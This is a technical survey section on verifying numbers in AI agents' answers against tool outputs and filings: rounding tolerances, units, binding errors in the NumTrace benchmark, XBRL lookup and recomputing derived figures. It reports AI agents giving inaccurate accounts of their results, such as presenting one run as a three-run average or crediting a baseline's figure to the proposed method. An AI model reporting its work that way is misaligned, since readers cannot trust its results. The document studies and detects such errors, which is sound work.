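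**Whole numbers with trailing zeros** do not show where the rounding stopped. "2,850,000 shares" could be an exact count or a number rounded to the nearest ten thousand. A program that treats it as exact will reject the claim against a tool value of 2,854,645. A program that ignores the trailing zeros will allow a tolerance of 5,000 and accept it. Ignoring the zeros can make the tolerance far too wide. In the sales data, "$400 thousand" would have a tolerance of 50 and match both North's 412.6 and East's 351.4. It is safer to treat trailing zeros as exact unless the claim has a hedge or a scale word. Trailing zeros after a decimal point always count, because someone who writes 5.70 has stated two decimal places.

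Answers often express a number's **sign** in words. If a tool returns a change of −3.2% and the answer says that sales "fell by 3.2%", the claim is correct, but a formula that compares 3.2 with −3.2 finds a difference of 6.4. The program can convert "fell", "lost" and similar verbs to a minus sign before matching, but this needs care because "the loss fell by 3.2%" describes an improvement. Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing only absolute values, so "rose by 3.2%" would also match. Among 350 claims that stated the direction of a change and passed this value test, 20 had the direction wrong. Their separate binding test rejected all 20, but a program that only matched values would have accepted them.

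### Converting units

Units have to agree before any of these rules can work. Converting the tool value to the claim's unit is safest, because *d* then still refers to the digits in the answer. If the answer says 8.0%, the half-unit rule allows an error of 0.05 percentage points. A program that converts the claim to 0.08 before counting decimals would allow an error of 0.5 percentage points.

The most common mismatch is between percentages and fractions, as when a tool returns 0.0804 and the answer says 8.04%. Alfaqeeh and colleagues test the claim against the tool value and, only if the claim is a percentage, also against that value multiplied by 100. This still accepts a wrong claim of "0.52%" when the tool returns 0.52 to mean 52%, because the claim matches the unscaled value. Only the field's label or documentation shows which form the tool uses. The answer's unit can also be unclear,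 and the grading instructions in *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* treat it as ambiguous if a percentage lacks both the percent sign and the word "percent".

A checking program needs to treat percentage points and percent as different units. If a profit margin rises from 20% to 25%, it has risen by 5 percentage points, or by 25%. A program that treats the two units as the same would accept "the margin rose by 5%" for this change, but that describes a rise from 20% to 21%.

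The meaning of an abbreviation such as "M" depends on the field. In the answers that Srishankar and colleagues standardise, "M" stands for million. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes UnitGraph Verifier, a program that checks scientific summaries and reads "M" as moles per litre. In some financial documents, "M" means thousand and "MM" means million. A general-purpose table of abbreviations will therefore cause mistakes, so a checking program needs a table that fits its data.

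Currencies have no fixed conversion factor. If a tool returns euros and the answer uses dollars, the check needs an exchange rate for the right date, and that rate should also come from a tool output. The converted amount is a derived figure. A symbol does not always identify the currency, since Canada and Australia also use "$". Ignoring the symbol is worse, because €412.6 thousand would then match $412.6 thousand. The *LongDS-Bench* grader ignores currency symbols, which is reasonable only if the question already specifies the currency.

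Physical units mostly convert by fixed factors, so a table is enough. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* uses a table that also covers compound units, such as mass per volume, and temperature scales with different zero points. To convert 20 °C to kelvins, the program adds 273.15, but a rise of 2 °C is a rise of 2 kelvins. The choice of scale also affects a relative tolerance. A 5% tolerance on 20 °C is 1 degree if a program compares in Celsius, but nearly 15 degrees if it compares in kelvins, because the same temperature is 293.15 kelvins. A program that compares in kelvins would therefore accept anything from about 5 °C to 35 °C.

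UnitGraph Verifier adds two tests for each pair of quantities that it compares. It reports a unit error if their dimensions differ, for example if one is a mass and the other a volume. It reports a scale error if the value *q*<sub>*s*</sub> in the summary and the value *q*<sub>*e*</sub> in the evidence differ by a factor of ten or more:

|log<sub>10</sub>(*q*<sub>*s*</sub>/*q*<sub>*e*</sub>)| ≥ 1

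These tests catch a misplaced "milli" or "kilo", but neither would catch "5 pounds" written for 5 kilograms, because both units measure mass and they differ only by a factor of about 2.2.

Converting between time zones adds or subtracts hours instead of multiplying by a factor. In Berlin, 23:30 UTC on 31 December is 00:30 on 1 January, so a correct conversion can change the date, the quarter and the year. A daily sales total cannot be converted this way, because 1 January in Berlin covers different hours from 1 January in UTC. The program would need the individual sales with their times to calculate the total for the other time zone.

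### Declared units and guessed factors

If both the claim and the tool output state their units, the program can calculate the one correct conversion. The environmental-science grader converts only in this case. If a unit is missing, a program can try several factors and accept the claim if any of them fits. *FinLFQA* (2025), a benchmark of long answers to financial questions, combines a relative tolerance of 1% with seven factors: 1, 100, 1,000, 1,000,000, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.000001. With these factors, the program can match 3 million to 3,000 thousand even if it misses the scale words.

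Each extra factor also makes a wrong number more likely to match by chance. Suppose a model invents a profit margin between 1.0% and 9.9%, with one decimal. There are 90 such margins, and under the half-unit rule none of them matches any of the four regional sales figures. If the program also tries the factor 0.01, the sales figures become 4.126, 2.879, 3.514 and 2.037, and four of the 90 margins match: 4.1%, 2.9%, 3.5% and 2.0%. The program would then trace an invented margin of 4.1% to North's sales. In general, *n* tool values and *k* factors give up to *n* · *k* numbers to match, so four sales figures and the seven factors in *FinLFQA* give 28 possible matches.

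A program can limit this by trying a factor only when the claim gives a reason for it, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues do with percentages. Meng and colleagues similarly convert between percentages and fractions and between milliseconds and seconds, two common confusions in experiment logs.

NumTrace tries more factors but relies on a second test. Its value rule for copied figures passes a claim if, for some *s* in {10<sup>−3</sup>, 1, 10<sup>3</sup>, 10<sup>6</sup>, 10<sup>9</sup>},

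| |*v*| − *s*|*u*| | ≤ *h* · *q*/2

Here *u* is the number as printed in the filing, *q* is one unit of the claim's last digit, and *h* is 2 if the claim has a hedge and 1 otherwise. For the bank filing that prints $542, the value rule accepts "$0.54 million". The factor 1,000 turns 542 into 542,000, which differs from 540,000 by 2,000, less than the 5,000 that makes up half a unit of the last digit. The binding test then rejects the claim because its unit is wrong. Zhu and colleagues separate the two tests so that they can tell a copying error from a misread unit. A program that used the value rule without the binding test would accept amounts that are wrong by a factor of a thousand or more.

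### When the unit is not beside the number

Sometimes neither the number nor its column heading shows the unit. In NumTrace, the text that agents read lists the value of each Form 13F position without a unit. According to US Securities and Exchange Commission guidance that Zhu and colleagues cite, these values are in thousands of dollars if the form was filed before 3 January 2023 and in dollars if it was filed on or after that date.

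Managers file after a quarter ends, so the reports for September 2022 use thousands and the reports for December 2022 use dollars. If a position was worth $10 million on both dates, the first report shows 10,000 and the second shows 10,000,000. An agent that reads both as dollars will report a false gain of $9.99 million. NumTrace has 40 questions about these two quarters. The binding was correct for 97.8% of the scored numbers from GPT-6 Astra, 92.7% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 79.3% from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, although each rate is based on fewer than 60 numbers.

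Trying the factor 1,000 doesn't help here, because it makes both readings pass. When the program builds the evidence pool, it has to apply the filing rule and store the resulting unit with each value. The rule depends on the filing date, not the quarter, so an amendment filed in February 2023 to the September 2022 report would be in dollars.

Even then the unit may be wrong, because managers can make mistakes on the form. Dividing a position's value by its number of shares gives an implied share price. Zhu and colleagues found 13 cases, each covering one manager in one quarter, where these prices indicated a different unit from the one the rule required. They kept the rule's unit for their reference answers. A system that answers investors' questions could instead flag such rows, since an implied price a thousand times too high or too low is a clear sign of a unit error.

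### Choosing a rule

For copied figures, the half-unit rule with declared units is a good default. Other rules suit particular kinds of data. The table shows which figures each rule accepts when the tool value is 0.840.

| Rule | Claims it accepts for 0.840 | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | "0.840" only | Account numbers, codes and other identifiers |
| Exact value | 0.84 and 0.840 | Drug doses, exact counts |
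| Half a unit of the claim's last digit | 0.840, 0.84, 0.8 and 1, but not 0.85 | Most figures copied from tool outputs |
| Both sides rounded to one decimal | Anything from 0.75 to just under 0.85 | Data whose publisher prescribes one decimal, if the claim also has one |
| Fixed tolerance of 0.01 | 0.83 to 0.85 | Values of similar size, such as accuracies |
| Relative tolerance of 5% | 0.798 to 0.882 | Values read from charts, some long calculations |
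| Larger of 0.01 and 5% | 0.798 to 0.882; for a tool value of zero, −0.01 to 0.01 | Measurements that can be close to zero |
| Tolerance of 0.01 only with a hedge | "about 0.85", but not "0.85" | News and other general writing |
| Half a unit, with factors 1, 100 and 1,000 | As for half a unit, and also 84 and 840 | Data with missing units, if a separate test checks the unit |

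## When a figure exists in the data but describes something else

Every matching rule described so far compares only numbers, so none can detect that the 287.9 given for East is South's figure. Narrowing the tolerance does not help, because 287.9 exactly matches a value in the data.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested a plain value match on numbers that human annotators had judged unsupported in AI-written papers. The match accepted 95% of these numbers in one sample and 87% in another.

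### The five fields of a binding

For one number in a Form 13F, Zhu and colleagues record the entity (Oaktree Capital Management), concept (the value of its position in a particular security), period (the fourth quarter of 2024), unit (US dollars) and scope (a single filer). A claim about that number has the right binding only if it matches all five fields. The table shows an error that an agent made in each field.

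| Field | What it identifies | An agent's error |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | The company, person or investment manager | Claude Opus 5.5 gave 23,240,649 Broadcom shares as the Prudential group's holding. They belong to one member, Jennison Associates; the group held 28,526,203. |
| Concept | The quantity measured | Claude Opus 5.5 gave ExxonMobil's debt due within one year as $4,892 million. That is only the long-term debt falling due; the total is $4,955 million. |
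| Period | The date or time span | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took the current portion of Microsoft's long-term debt, 7,832, from a first-quarter report and gave it as the figure for the end of fiscal 2026, which was 9,227. |
| Unit | The currency or measure, with its scale | Claude Opus 5.5 read a column in dollars as thousands and turned $542 into "$0.54 million". |
| Scope | How much the figure covers | GPT-6 Astra gave one firm's 256 Take-Two shares as the total for the Point72 group. |

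One mistake can affect several fields. The Point72 answer gets both the entity and the scope wrong, because the 256 shares belong to a member firm and the question was about the group. Concept errors were the most common, occurring in 64% of the claims that had correct digits but a wrong binding.

The ExxonMobil case shows that a check also has to take the question into account. GPT-6 Astra used the same row as Claude but correctly described the figure as "long-term debt due within one year". The question asked for all debt due within a year, which includes another $63 million in bank loans. A program that compares the sentence only with the filing would pass this answer, but Zhu and colleagues fail it because they take the required concept from the question. A system that repairs answers should distinguish a true sentence that answers a different question from a false sentence, because the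 two need different corrections.

A binding can also fail when the claim is true. An agent asked about Apple's proxy statement for fiscal 2022 (the annual filing that covers executive pay) copied a 50% limit from the fiscal 2024 statement. The limit was the same in both years, so the answer was right but the evidence was for the wrong year. Of 374 claims that had correct digits, a wrong binding and a numeric reference answer, 37 matched the reference answer, so comparing answers with a key would have missed those binding errors.

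### The NumTrace benchmark

NumTrace contains 540 questions about 2,163 documents from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing database. Of these, 120 concern financial statements, 200 concern deferred compensation (pay that executives will receive later), and 220 concern Form 13F holdings. Zhu and colleagues fixed the set of documents in advance and wrote rules that extract the reference answers from them. A programmer who had not seen their code reimplemented the written rules and got the same result for 443 of 444 sampled answers. This confirms that the code follows the rules, but it doesn't test whether they interpret the filings correctly.

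Each agent searches the documents, quotes the lines it needs and writes a short report with citations. A scoring program then gives every number in the report three verdicts:

- **Value:** do the digits and the arithmetic match the cited source?
- **Binding:** does the number refer to what the claim says it does?
- **Support:** is the cited document authoritative and current, and does it back both the number and its binding?

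The figure of 256 shares passes on value but fails on binding. It also fails on support, because the cited row does not give a group total. The support verdict also covers figures from outdated documents. One agent took a limit of 100% from a Coca-Cola plan that a later version had replaced, although the proxy statement named in the question gave 95%.

Zhu and colleagues call a claim that passes on value and fails on binding a "right number, wrong account" (RNWA) error. For claim *i*, let *V*<sub>*i*</sub> be 1 if it passes the value check and 0 if it fails, and let *B*<sub>*i*</sub> be the same for binding. With *N* scored claims, the RNWA rate is

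*r* = (1/*N*) · Σ *V*<sub>*i*</sub>(1 − *B*<sub>*i*</sub>)

The product *V*<sub>*i*</sub>(1 − *B*<sub>*i*</sub>) is 1 only for a claim that passes on value and fails on binding, so *r* is the share of claims that a value check would wrongly accept. The program has to keep both verdicts for every claim because subtracting one overall pass rate from the other does not give this share. Suppose that 90 of 100 claims pass on value and 90 pass on binding. The RNWA rate is zero if the same ten claims fail both checks, but it is 10% if ten fail on value and a different ten fail on binding.

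| Agent | Scored claims | Value pass | Binding pass | RNWA rate | RNWA share of failing claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,454 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% | 81.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,347 | 98.8% | 94.7% | 5.3% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1,568 | 95.2% | 84.6% | 14.9% | 67.5% |

Between two thirds and four fifths of each agent's failing claims, meaning those that failed any of the three checks, were RNWA errors. The shares are this high partly because correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs also counts as an RNWA error, even though the agent may not have mislabelled any single number. Excluding those results lowers the shares to 72%, 62% and 54%, still more than half for every agent.

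The table does not rank the models, because Claude and GPT declined to answer about 17% of the items and DeepSeek only 3%, so DeepSeek attempted more of the hard ones. The scorer also had no reference for 37% of the numbers Claude wrote, compared with 4% for GPT.

### Totals for groups of firms

Binding errors were concentrated in the Form 13F questions, where 65% to 83% of claims passed the binding check, compared with 92% to 100% for financial statements and deferred compensation. Within Form 13F, the binding pass rate was 87.8% to 100% for questions about one filer's position, but only 41.9% to 48.5% for questions about the combined holding of affiliated firms. About 91% of the claims about combined holdings still passed the value check.

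No row in the filings contains a group's total, so an agent has to find the member firms' filings and decide which rows count. Each row has a column naming the other managers that share the position, and a member's row counts only if those names lead to the group's main filer or to a manager on that filer's list. The agents often skipped this work. Group questions made up 11% of the benchmark but accounted for 172 of the 394 RNWA errors, and in half of those 172 the agent reported only one filer's own position. Some of these errors may be due to search, since an agent can't add up filings it never retrieved.

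In 24 of the 60 group questions, no other member's rows counted in that quarter, so the main filer's own holding was the correct total. An agent that always reported the main filer's holding would be right on 40% of the questions, close to what the three agents achieved. The comparison is rough because the pass rates are percentages of claims, not questions. The questions also cover only nine groups. When Zhu and colleagues recalculated Claude's 48.5% by repeatedly resampling the groups, the 95% interval ran from 28.6% to 68.1%.

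### How often the scorer is wrong

The program that produced all these rates also makes binding errors. To measure them, a financial analyst compared 360 scored claims with the original filings. When the sample is weighted to represent all scored claims, an estimated 4.9% of the claims that passed on binding were wrong and 19.8% of those that failed were correct. The two kinds of error partly cancel out, so correcting for them lowers the overall pass rate only from 90.6% to 88.0%. The errors matter more for a single claim, because about one in five binding failures is a false alarm.

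The scorer was too lenient on group totals. The analyst rejected 11 of the 14 sampled group claims that the scorer had passed and accepted only one of the 59 that it had failed. The scorer's value check was too strict, since 26 of the 31 sampled claims that failed it were correct. Agents therefore miscopy numbers even less often than the table suggests. The analyst saw labels from two language models before deciding, which may have influenced the result.

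An earlier version of the scorer gave Claude a binding pass rate of 70.8%, which rose to 93.8% after Zhu and colleagues fixed the scorer, with no change to Claude's answers. Of 224 apparent failures they examined, 172 were scorer errors, with causes such as dates written in free text. Anyone who builds a binding check should inspect its failures by hand before using them to judge a model.

### Misattributed results in research papers

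Unlike company filings, the files that an AI agent leaves behind after an experiment follow no strict rules about what each number means. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied such files in a benchmark where nine agents each worked on fifteen open research problems, and annotators labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions. Of the 211 numbers that were not settings or extraction errors, the annotators traced 158 to the right result. Another 47 appeared in the files only as a different result, and six did not appear at all.

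Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) had the wrong source. By design, the sample included many numbers that the automatic checker had approved, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%. Several papers reported one statistic as another. For example, a standard deviation of 0.0453 was reported as an error of 0.045. One paper reported the baseline's fidelity of 0.9992 as the proposed method's, and others presented a single run as the average of three.

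The 81% probably includes some invented numbers. Annotators chose the "wrong source" label whenever a value appeared anywhere in the files for a different quantity. Most of the deliberately wrong numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried also matched something in these files, so an invented number would usually have received the same label. The fidelity and standard-deviation examples look like real mix-ups. An overhead multiplier that matches only a timer reading could be a mix-up or an invented number.

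The labels seem fairly consistent. Two annotators from the research team independently labelled 48 of the numbers, with an initial Cohen's kappa of 0.75. After the main annotator revised four labels that conflicted with the written rules, kappa was 0.89 and agreement was 94%.

### Scoring the words around a number

Because the result files have no standard fields, Alfaqeeh and colleagues compare words instead. Let *C* be the set of content words around the claim, and let *E* be the set of words in the label, log line and file path of a matching value. The context score is

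*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| · √|*C*|)

The numerator counts the shared words. The denominator grows with the number of words in both sets, so a long, general label scores low even if it shares words with many claims. The score is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing. If several values match the claim, the program uses the highest score.

In the strict setting, the program certifies a claim only if its score is at least 0.12 and exceeds the scores of nearby wrong numbers, which guards against chance matches. The threshold is low. If the claim has ten content words and the label has six, two shared words are enough to meet it, since one gives a score of 0.08 and two give 0.17.

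Two claims from the study show how the score works. One paper reported that an entropy "rises … to 0.8749 bits". The program certified this claim because the best matching value, labelled `half_chain_entropy_bits`, had a score of 0.38. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder. The program did not certify this claim because the best of the 24 matching values in the files was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11. The annotators agreed in both cases.

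Word overlap works less well when the labels are nearly identical, as they are in the sales data. The sentence about North and East has eight content words: North, led, quarter, sales, thousand, East, came and second. Suppose 287.9 is labeled "South sales thousand dollars". The label shares "sales" and "thousand" with the sentence, and together they contain ten different words, so the score is 2 / (√10 · √8) = 0.22. That is above the threshold, and no other sales figure is close to 287.9, so the program would certify South's figure as East's.

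Comparing the sentence with the labels of other values would reveal the problem. The label of 351.4, "East sales thousand dollars", shares three words with the sentence and scores 0.35. If another value's label fits the sentence better than the matching value's label does, the program should not approve the figure.

### How well the context score works

The strict checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and annotators traced 78 of those, a precision of 92%. The result was similar on papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had set aside for a final test, where 27 of 29 certified claims were traceable. The context score accounts for this precision. Without it, a value match that ignored bulk data had a precision of 77%, hardly better than the 75% from accepting every number.

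The tradeoff is that the checker certifies few claims. Its recall, the share of traceable claims that it certifies, was 34% in the final test after weighting. Its coverage, the share of all real claims that it certifies, was 23%, so a reader would still have to check about three quarters of a paper's numbers by other means.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared several methods on 129 numbers that they had not used for tuning:

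| Method | Numbers accepted | Traceable among them | Share of traceable numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value match | 127 | 94 | 100% |
| Sentence embeddings | 21 | 20 | 21% |
| Strict checker | 57 | 51 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 97% |
| Strict checker and Opus 5.5 agree | 52 | 51 | 54% |

Sentence embeddings turn each text into a list of numbers so that a program can compare meanings instead of exact words. This helps with paraphrases, but labels in result files depend on exact terms. The `std` in `rel_l2_std`, for example, marks a standard deviation, and a general-purpose embedding can easily miss the difference between that and a mean.

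Opus 5.5 found almost all the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers in the full sample, while the strict checker accepted seven. Because the model accepted far more numbers of every kind, the error rate among accepted numbers in the table was about one in ten for both (11 of 102 for the model and 6 of 57 for the checker). Numbers approved by either are therefore about equally reliable, but the checker is better for catching errors, provided that a person reviews the numbers it rejects. When both had to accept a number, only one of the 52 accepted was wrong.

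### Uncertified does not mean false

In the final test, annotators could trace 57% of the numbers that the strict checker did not certify, compared with 72% in the development sample (both percentages are weighted). A system that deleted every uncertified number would therefore remove more correct results than wrong ones.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable claims that the checker had missed. In 13 cases it found the right value, but the score fell just short, usually because the sentence contained several results and the extra words lowered the overlap. In six cases, wrong numbers nearby matched equally well, as happens in dense grids of similar results. In the other 18, a different entry scored best, often a log line or an entry with a general label.

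Across 99 submissions, the checker certified an average of 76% of the numbers in papers by the GPT-6 Astra agent and 14% in papers by the Opus 5.5 agent. Checking only whether each value appeared somewhere in the agent's files would hardly distinguish the two, since about 99% of each agent's numbers did. The checker processed only four of the Astra papers, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues regard their explanation for the low Opus 5.5 figure as a hypothesis that needs more labelled examples, so the gap doesn't show that Opus 5.5 misattributed most of its numbers.

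### Looking up a figure by its label

The methods above start with the number, find equal values and then examine their labels. If the data has reliable labels, a program can instead look up the value that the sentence describes and compare only that value with the claim. For East's sales, it would find 351.4 and reject 287.9. This prevents unrelated values in the pool from matching the claim.

Financial statements suit this approach because US companies file them in XBRL, a format that attaches machine-readable tags to each number. The tags identify the company, the accounting concept, the period and the unit. Agentic FinSearch's *XBRL Validation Pipeline* uses them in a browser extension from the FinGPT project, which develops language models for finance. It works in three steps:

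1. It breaks a claim such as "Apple's Q3 2024 gross profit was $28.3 billion" into entity, concept, period, unit, context (such as a business segment) and value. For the concept, it has to choose an existing tag from the official US list, so it can't invent one.
2. It looks up the value with those tags in a filing.
3. It compares the two values and marks the claim as verified, mismatched, skipped or not applicable.

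The weak point is the choice of tag, because the program can choose one that exists but is wrong. For example, if an answer gives ExxonMobil's debt due within a year as $4,892 million and the program chooses the tag for long-term debt falling due, it will find exactly that value and mark the incorrect answer as verified.

Version 0.16.0 of Agentic FinSearch covers only three filings, from Apple, Microsoft and Tesla for fiscal 2023, and three checks: gross margin, the current ratio (current assets divided by current liabilities) and whether the balance sheet balances. It would therefore skip its own example about Apple's 2024 gross profit. The tolerance is the larger of 0.01% of the expected value and 0.005. If the program stores gross margin as a fraction, 0.005 is half a percentage point, which is wide for a figure that people usually quote to one decimal place. The system's documentation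 gives no accuracy results.

*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) tested a similar method on answers from six language models. For each input to a calculation, the program requires an XBRL fact with the right concept, period and unit. It uses the value from the filing even if the model quoted a different one. If it can't establish an input or a formula, it gives no verdict. On three sets of questions, the program accepted no answer that was known to be wrong. A language model acting as judge accepted 87 wrong answers from Qwen3-30B on the largest set of 600 questions.

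However, that set favours the program, because the questions come from calculation relationships that companies declare in their filings, and the program checks answers against the same relationships. On the other two sets, it abstained on 18% to 51% of the questions, depending on the set and the model that answered. It also rejected correct answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest model on the 600 questions, it accepted 35 correct answers and rejected 73. Some of these rejections were themselves binding errors, as when the program compared a correct figure for fiscal 2025 with facts from fiscal 2026.

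*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) also compares value, unit, period and entity with table cells, but it combines the results into one label. A user can't tell from the label "contradicted" whether the model miscopied the number or took it from the wrong row. NumTrace gives separate verdicts, so the user can see which error to correct.

### What each method needs from the data

Word overlap needs the least preparation. It works on ordinary result files and on answers in plain prose, as long as the labels are descriptive. A result saved as `baseline_test_error_mean` is much easier to check than one saved as `result_2`. Even with good labels, the method works poorly when many entries differ by a single word, as in the sales table.

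A model verifier can interpret abbreviations and paraphrases and doesn't need structured fields, but another component must first find the relevant evidence. In the comparison above, Opus 5.5 received only the three best candidates that the checker had retrieved.

Looking up a value by its label requires a complete set of fields for every value and a program that can derive the same fields from the answer. XBRL supplies most of this for financial statements, but Hall and colleagues still had to compile a list of 126 financial concepts and 59 metrics to connect everyday terms with XBRL tags. Nineteen of the metrics apply to only one of their test sets, which suggests that new kinds of questions will need new entries.

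Form 13F has no XBRL tags that define a group's total, and the deferred-compensation tables are mostly untagged, so Zhu and colleagues had to write rules that define what these numbers mean. Across the benchmark, 216 rules affect the reference answers. Only 22 follow an official source, such as the form's instructions. Another team could reasonably have chosen differently for the other 194.

A company's own database is often easier to work with than any of these sources. In the sales example, the evidence pool already records each value's region and unit, so the program needs only a list of region names and synonyms to detect that the answer gives South's figure for East.

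## Figures computed from tool data: totals, averages and percentages

Looking up a figure by its label works only if the data contain an entry for it. A check that accepts only copied values therefore cannot trace a sales total, mean, regional share or growth rate that was correctly calculated from the data, although readers usually want these figures in a summary.

In *CryptoAnalystBench*, Eswaran, Golev and colleagues (2026) had five models answer 198 questions about cryptocurrencies using market data, web search and other tools. A judging model, DeepSeek V3.1, sorted the claims in each answer into exact (present in a tool output), derived (inferable from tool outputs) and fabricated. Between 23% and 33% of each model's claims were derived, and between 1.2% and 5.5% were fabricated. A check that accepts only claims copied from a tool output would reject both groups. Depending on the model,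 it would reject between 6 and 23 derived claims for every fabricated one.

That comparison makes copy-only checks look somewhat worse than they are. Under its instructions, the judge counts a claim as derivable if it follows by arithmetic, unit conversion, approximation or "reasonable interpretations", but an ordinary value match already handles many conversions and roundings. The claims include names and dates as well as numbers.

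Under the derivability rule, the judge has to explain how a claim follows from the tool outputs, but no program does the arithmetic and the judge is instructed to be lenient, so a slightly wrong total could pass as derived. Eswaran and colleagues found only fair to moderate agreement between the judge's quality scores and those of human experts, but that comparison did not cover the three provenance labels.

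To check derived figures more strictly, a program can either search for a calculation that produces the claimed number or rerun one that the model supplies.

### Searching for a calculation

Search needs only the finished text and the data. A basic version works as follows:

1. Take the number, its unit and the words that describe it from the claim.
2. Select the columns whose labels and units fit those words. Leave out any total rows, so that the program doesn't count the same sales twice.
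3. Choose the operation from the wording: a sum for "together", a mean for "average", a count for "how many", a difference for "more than", a ratio for "share", a percentage change for "grew". If no word gives a hint, try all six.
4. Choose the rows: the whole column, or the rows that meet a condition stated in the sentence.
5. Apply one operation. Allow a second only in listed combinations, such as dividing a value by its column total.
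6. Compare each result with the claim, within the tolerance. Record the calculation behind every match, and mark the claim as ambiguous if calculations with different meanings match.

The limit on columns prevents the program from adding dollars to numbers of employees. But the sum of figures in the same unit isn't always useful. For example, adding twelve months of sales gives the year's sales, but adding twelve month-end bank balances doesn't give a useful figure.

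*Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (Jo, Trummer and colleagues, 2018) describes AggChecker, an early system that compares newspaper articles and other texts with the databases they summarise. AggChecker translates each claim into possible database queries. Each query applies one of eight functions, including sums, averages, counts and percentages, to rows that match conditions such as "category = gambling". Even with queries limited to this form, the system typically runs tens of thousands of them for one article.

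AggChecker ranks queries by how well their terms fit the claim and the surrounding text, and by whether their results match the claimed number. For example, an article about suspended American football players states that one lifetime ban was for gambling. On wording alone, the best fit was a query that counts all gambling suspensions, which returns 5. A query that counts only indefinite gambling suspensions returns 1, and it moved to the top because that result matches the claim.

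Here the match led to the right query. Jo and colleagues assume that most published claims are correct, so they call such a match a strong but not decisive signal. That assumption can hide an error. If the article had wrongly given five lifetime bans for gambling, the match would have favoured the query that counts all gambling suspensions, and the checker could have accepted the wrong number.

Cell positions in a table can also be used to limit the search. Hasso Plattner Institute's *AggreCol* detects sums, differences, averages, divisions and relative changes in CSV files. It first looks for calculations over adjacent cells and removes spurious matches. It then skips the totals it has already found and looks for calculations over cells further apart. A provenance checker could search in the same order, since people usually put the values they add next to each other.

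### How many candidates there are

A candidate is any result that the program compares with the claim. The number of candidates depends mostly on which groups of values the program is allowed to combine.

| Calculation over *n* values | Candidates | *n* = 4 | *n* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of a whole column | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of two values | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 6 | 190 |
| Difference between two values, ignoring the sign | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 6 | 190 |
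| Ratio of two values | *n*(*n* − 1) | 12 | 380 |
| Percentage change between two values | *n*(*n* − 1) | 12 | 380 |
| Sum of any subset | 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 | 15 | 1,048,575 |

There are twice as many ratios as differences because dividing North by South gives a different result from dividing South by North. Each value is either in or out of a subset sum, so *n* values have 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 non-empty subsets, including the single values and the pairs. If the program adds only runs of two or more adjacent values, 20 values give 190 sums instead of more than a million.

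Allowing a second operation greatly increases the number of candidates again. Twenty values together with their pair sums, differences and ratios make 780 numbers. Dividing each of these by every other one gives 780 · 779 = 607,620 more. A computer can easily check that many, but each one is another number that an invented figure could match by chance.

### Replaying a stated calculation

If the model states how it calculated a figure, the program has only one calculation to test. For the sales total, the model could supply this expression:

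`rows[0].sales + rows[1].sales + rows[2].sales + rows[3].sales`

The program fetches the four values from the evidence pool, adds them and compares the sum with the claim. The expression should refer to tool values by location instead of repeating them, because a model can miscopy an input. Wu and colleagues' trading framework likewise requires evidence for every data value in a declared calculation.

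*EpiNarrate* (2026) describes a system that summarises epidemic projections. Before each bullet point, the model has to list the rows it used, their exact values and any arithmetic, and confirm that every number in the bullet appears in that list. The system removes these notes from the summary and keeps them as a log. A language model then checks the summary, allowing simple arithmetic such as 208,683 − 130,196 = 78,487. The log makes the calculation visible, but a language model's check is weaker than rerunning the calculation with a fixed program. The checking model also receives the log, which the first model wrote, as one of its sources.

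*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) applies replay to scientific papers whose authors have supplied no expressions. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 read a paper separately and list numerical statements to verify. Each statement gets one of eleven types, such as a row total, a ratio, a difference or percentages that should add up to 100. The system sets aside any statement that only one model found, and GPT-4.1 re-reads the rest. Language models choose the calculation and the inputs, and Python code then does the arithmetic and checks whether the numbers agree, using one fixed function for each type.

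Replay is still necessary when the model has a calculator tool, because the model writes the calculator's inputs. If it invents a margin of 28% and enters 0.28 × 100, the calculator returns 28, and the invented figure then matches a tool output. The program should accept a calculator's result only if it can also trace the inputs.

Like any recomputation, replay does not detect correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, such as a total that leaves out the West region. It also misses a wrong operation, as when a model calculates an average by dividing a four-region total by three. The model's own expression doesn't show which calculation the claim requires, so the program must get that information from another source to detect these errors.

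### VeriFin: a formula from outside the answer

VeriFin, by Hall and colleagues, establishes the formula independently of the answer. A language model reads the question and the filing, then proposes a formula with its inputs, periods and units. The program accepts the formula only if it has support from the question, the calculation relationships the company declared in its filing, a list of standard financial metrics, or a definition in the filing's text.

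For a subtotal, the company's declaration gives the formula directly:

*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*n*</sub>) = Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*x*<sub>*i*</sub>

Each *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is a line in the statement, and its weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is +1 if the line adds to the subtotal or −1 if it reduces it. For example, Apple's operating expenses for fiscal 2025 were $62,151 million, the sum of $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling, general and administrative costs. An answer that omitted either line would fail, even if its arithmetic were otherwise correct.

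The program passes the filed values, the formula and the claim to Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of mathematical conditions can all hold at once. The claim is classed as verified if they can and violated if they can't. For a sum of two numbers, ordinary code would give the same result, but the solver also identifies which conditions conflict.

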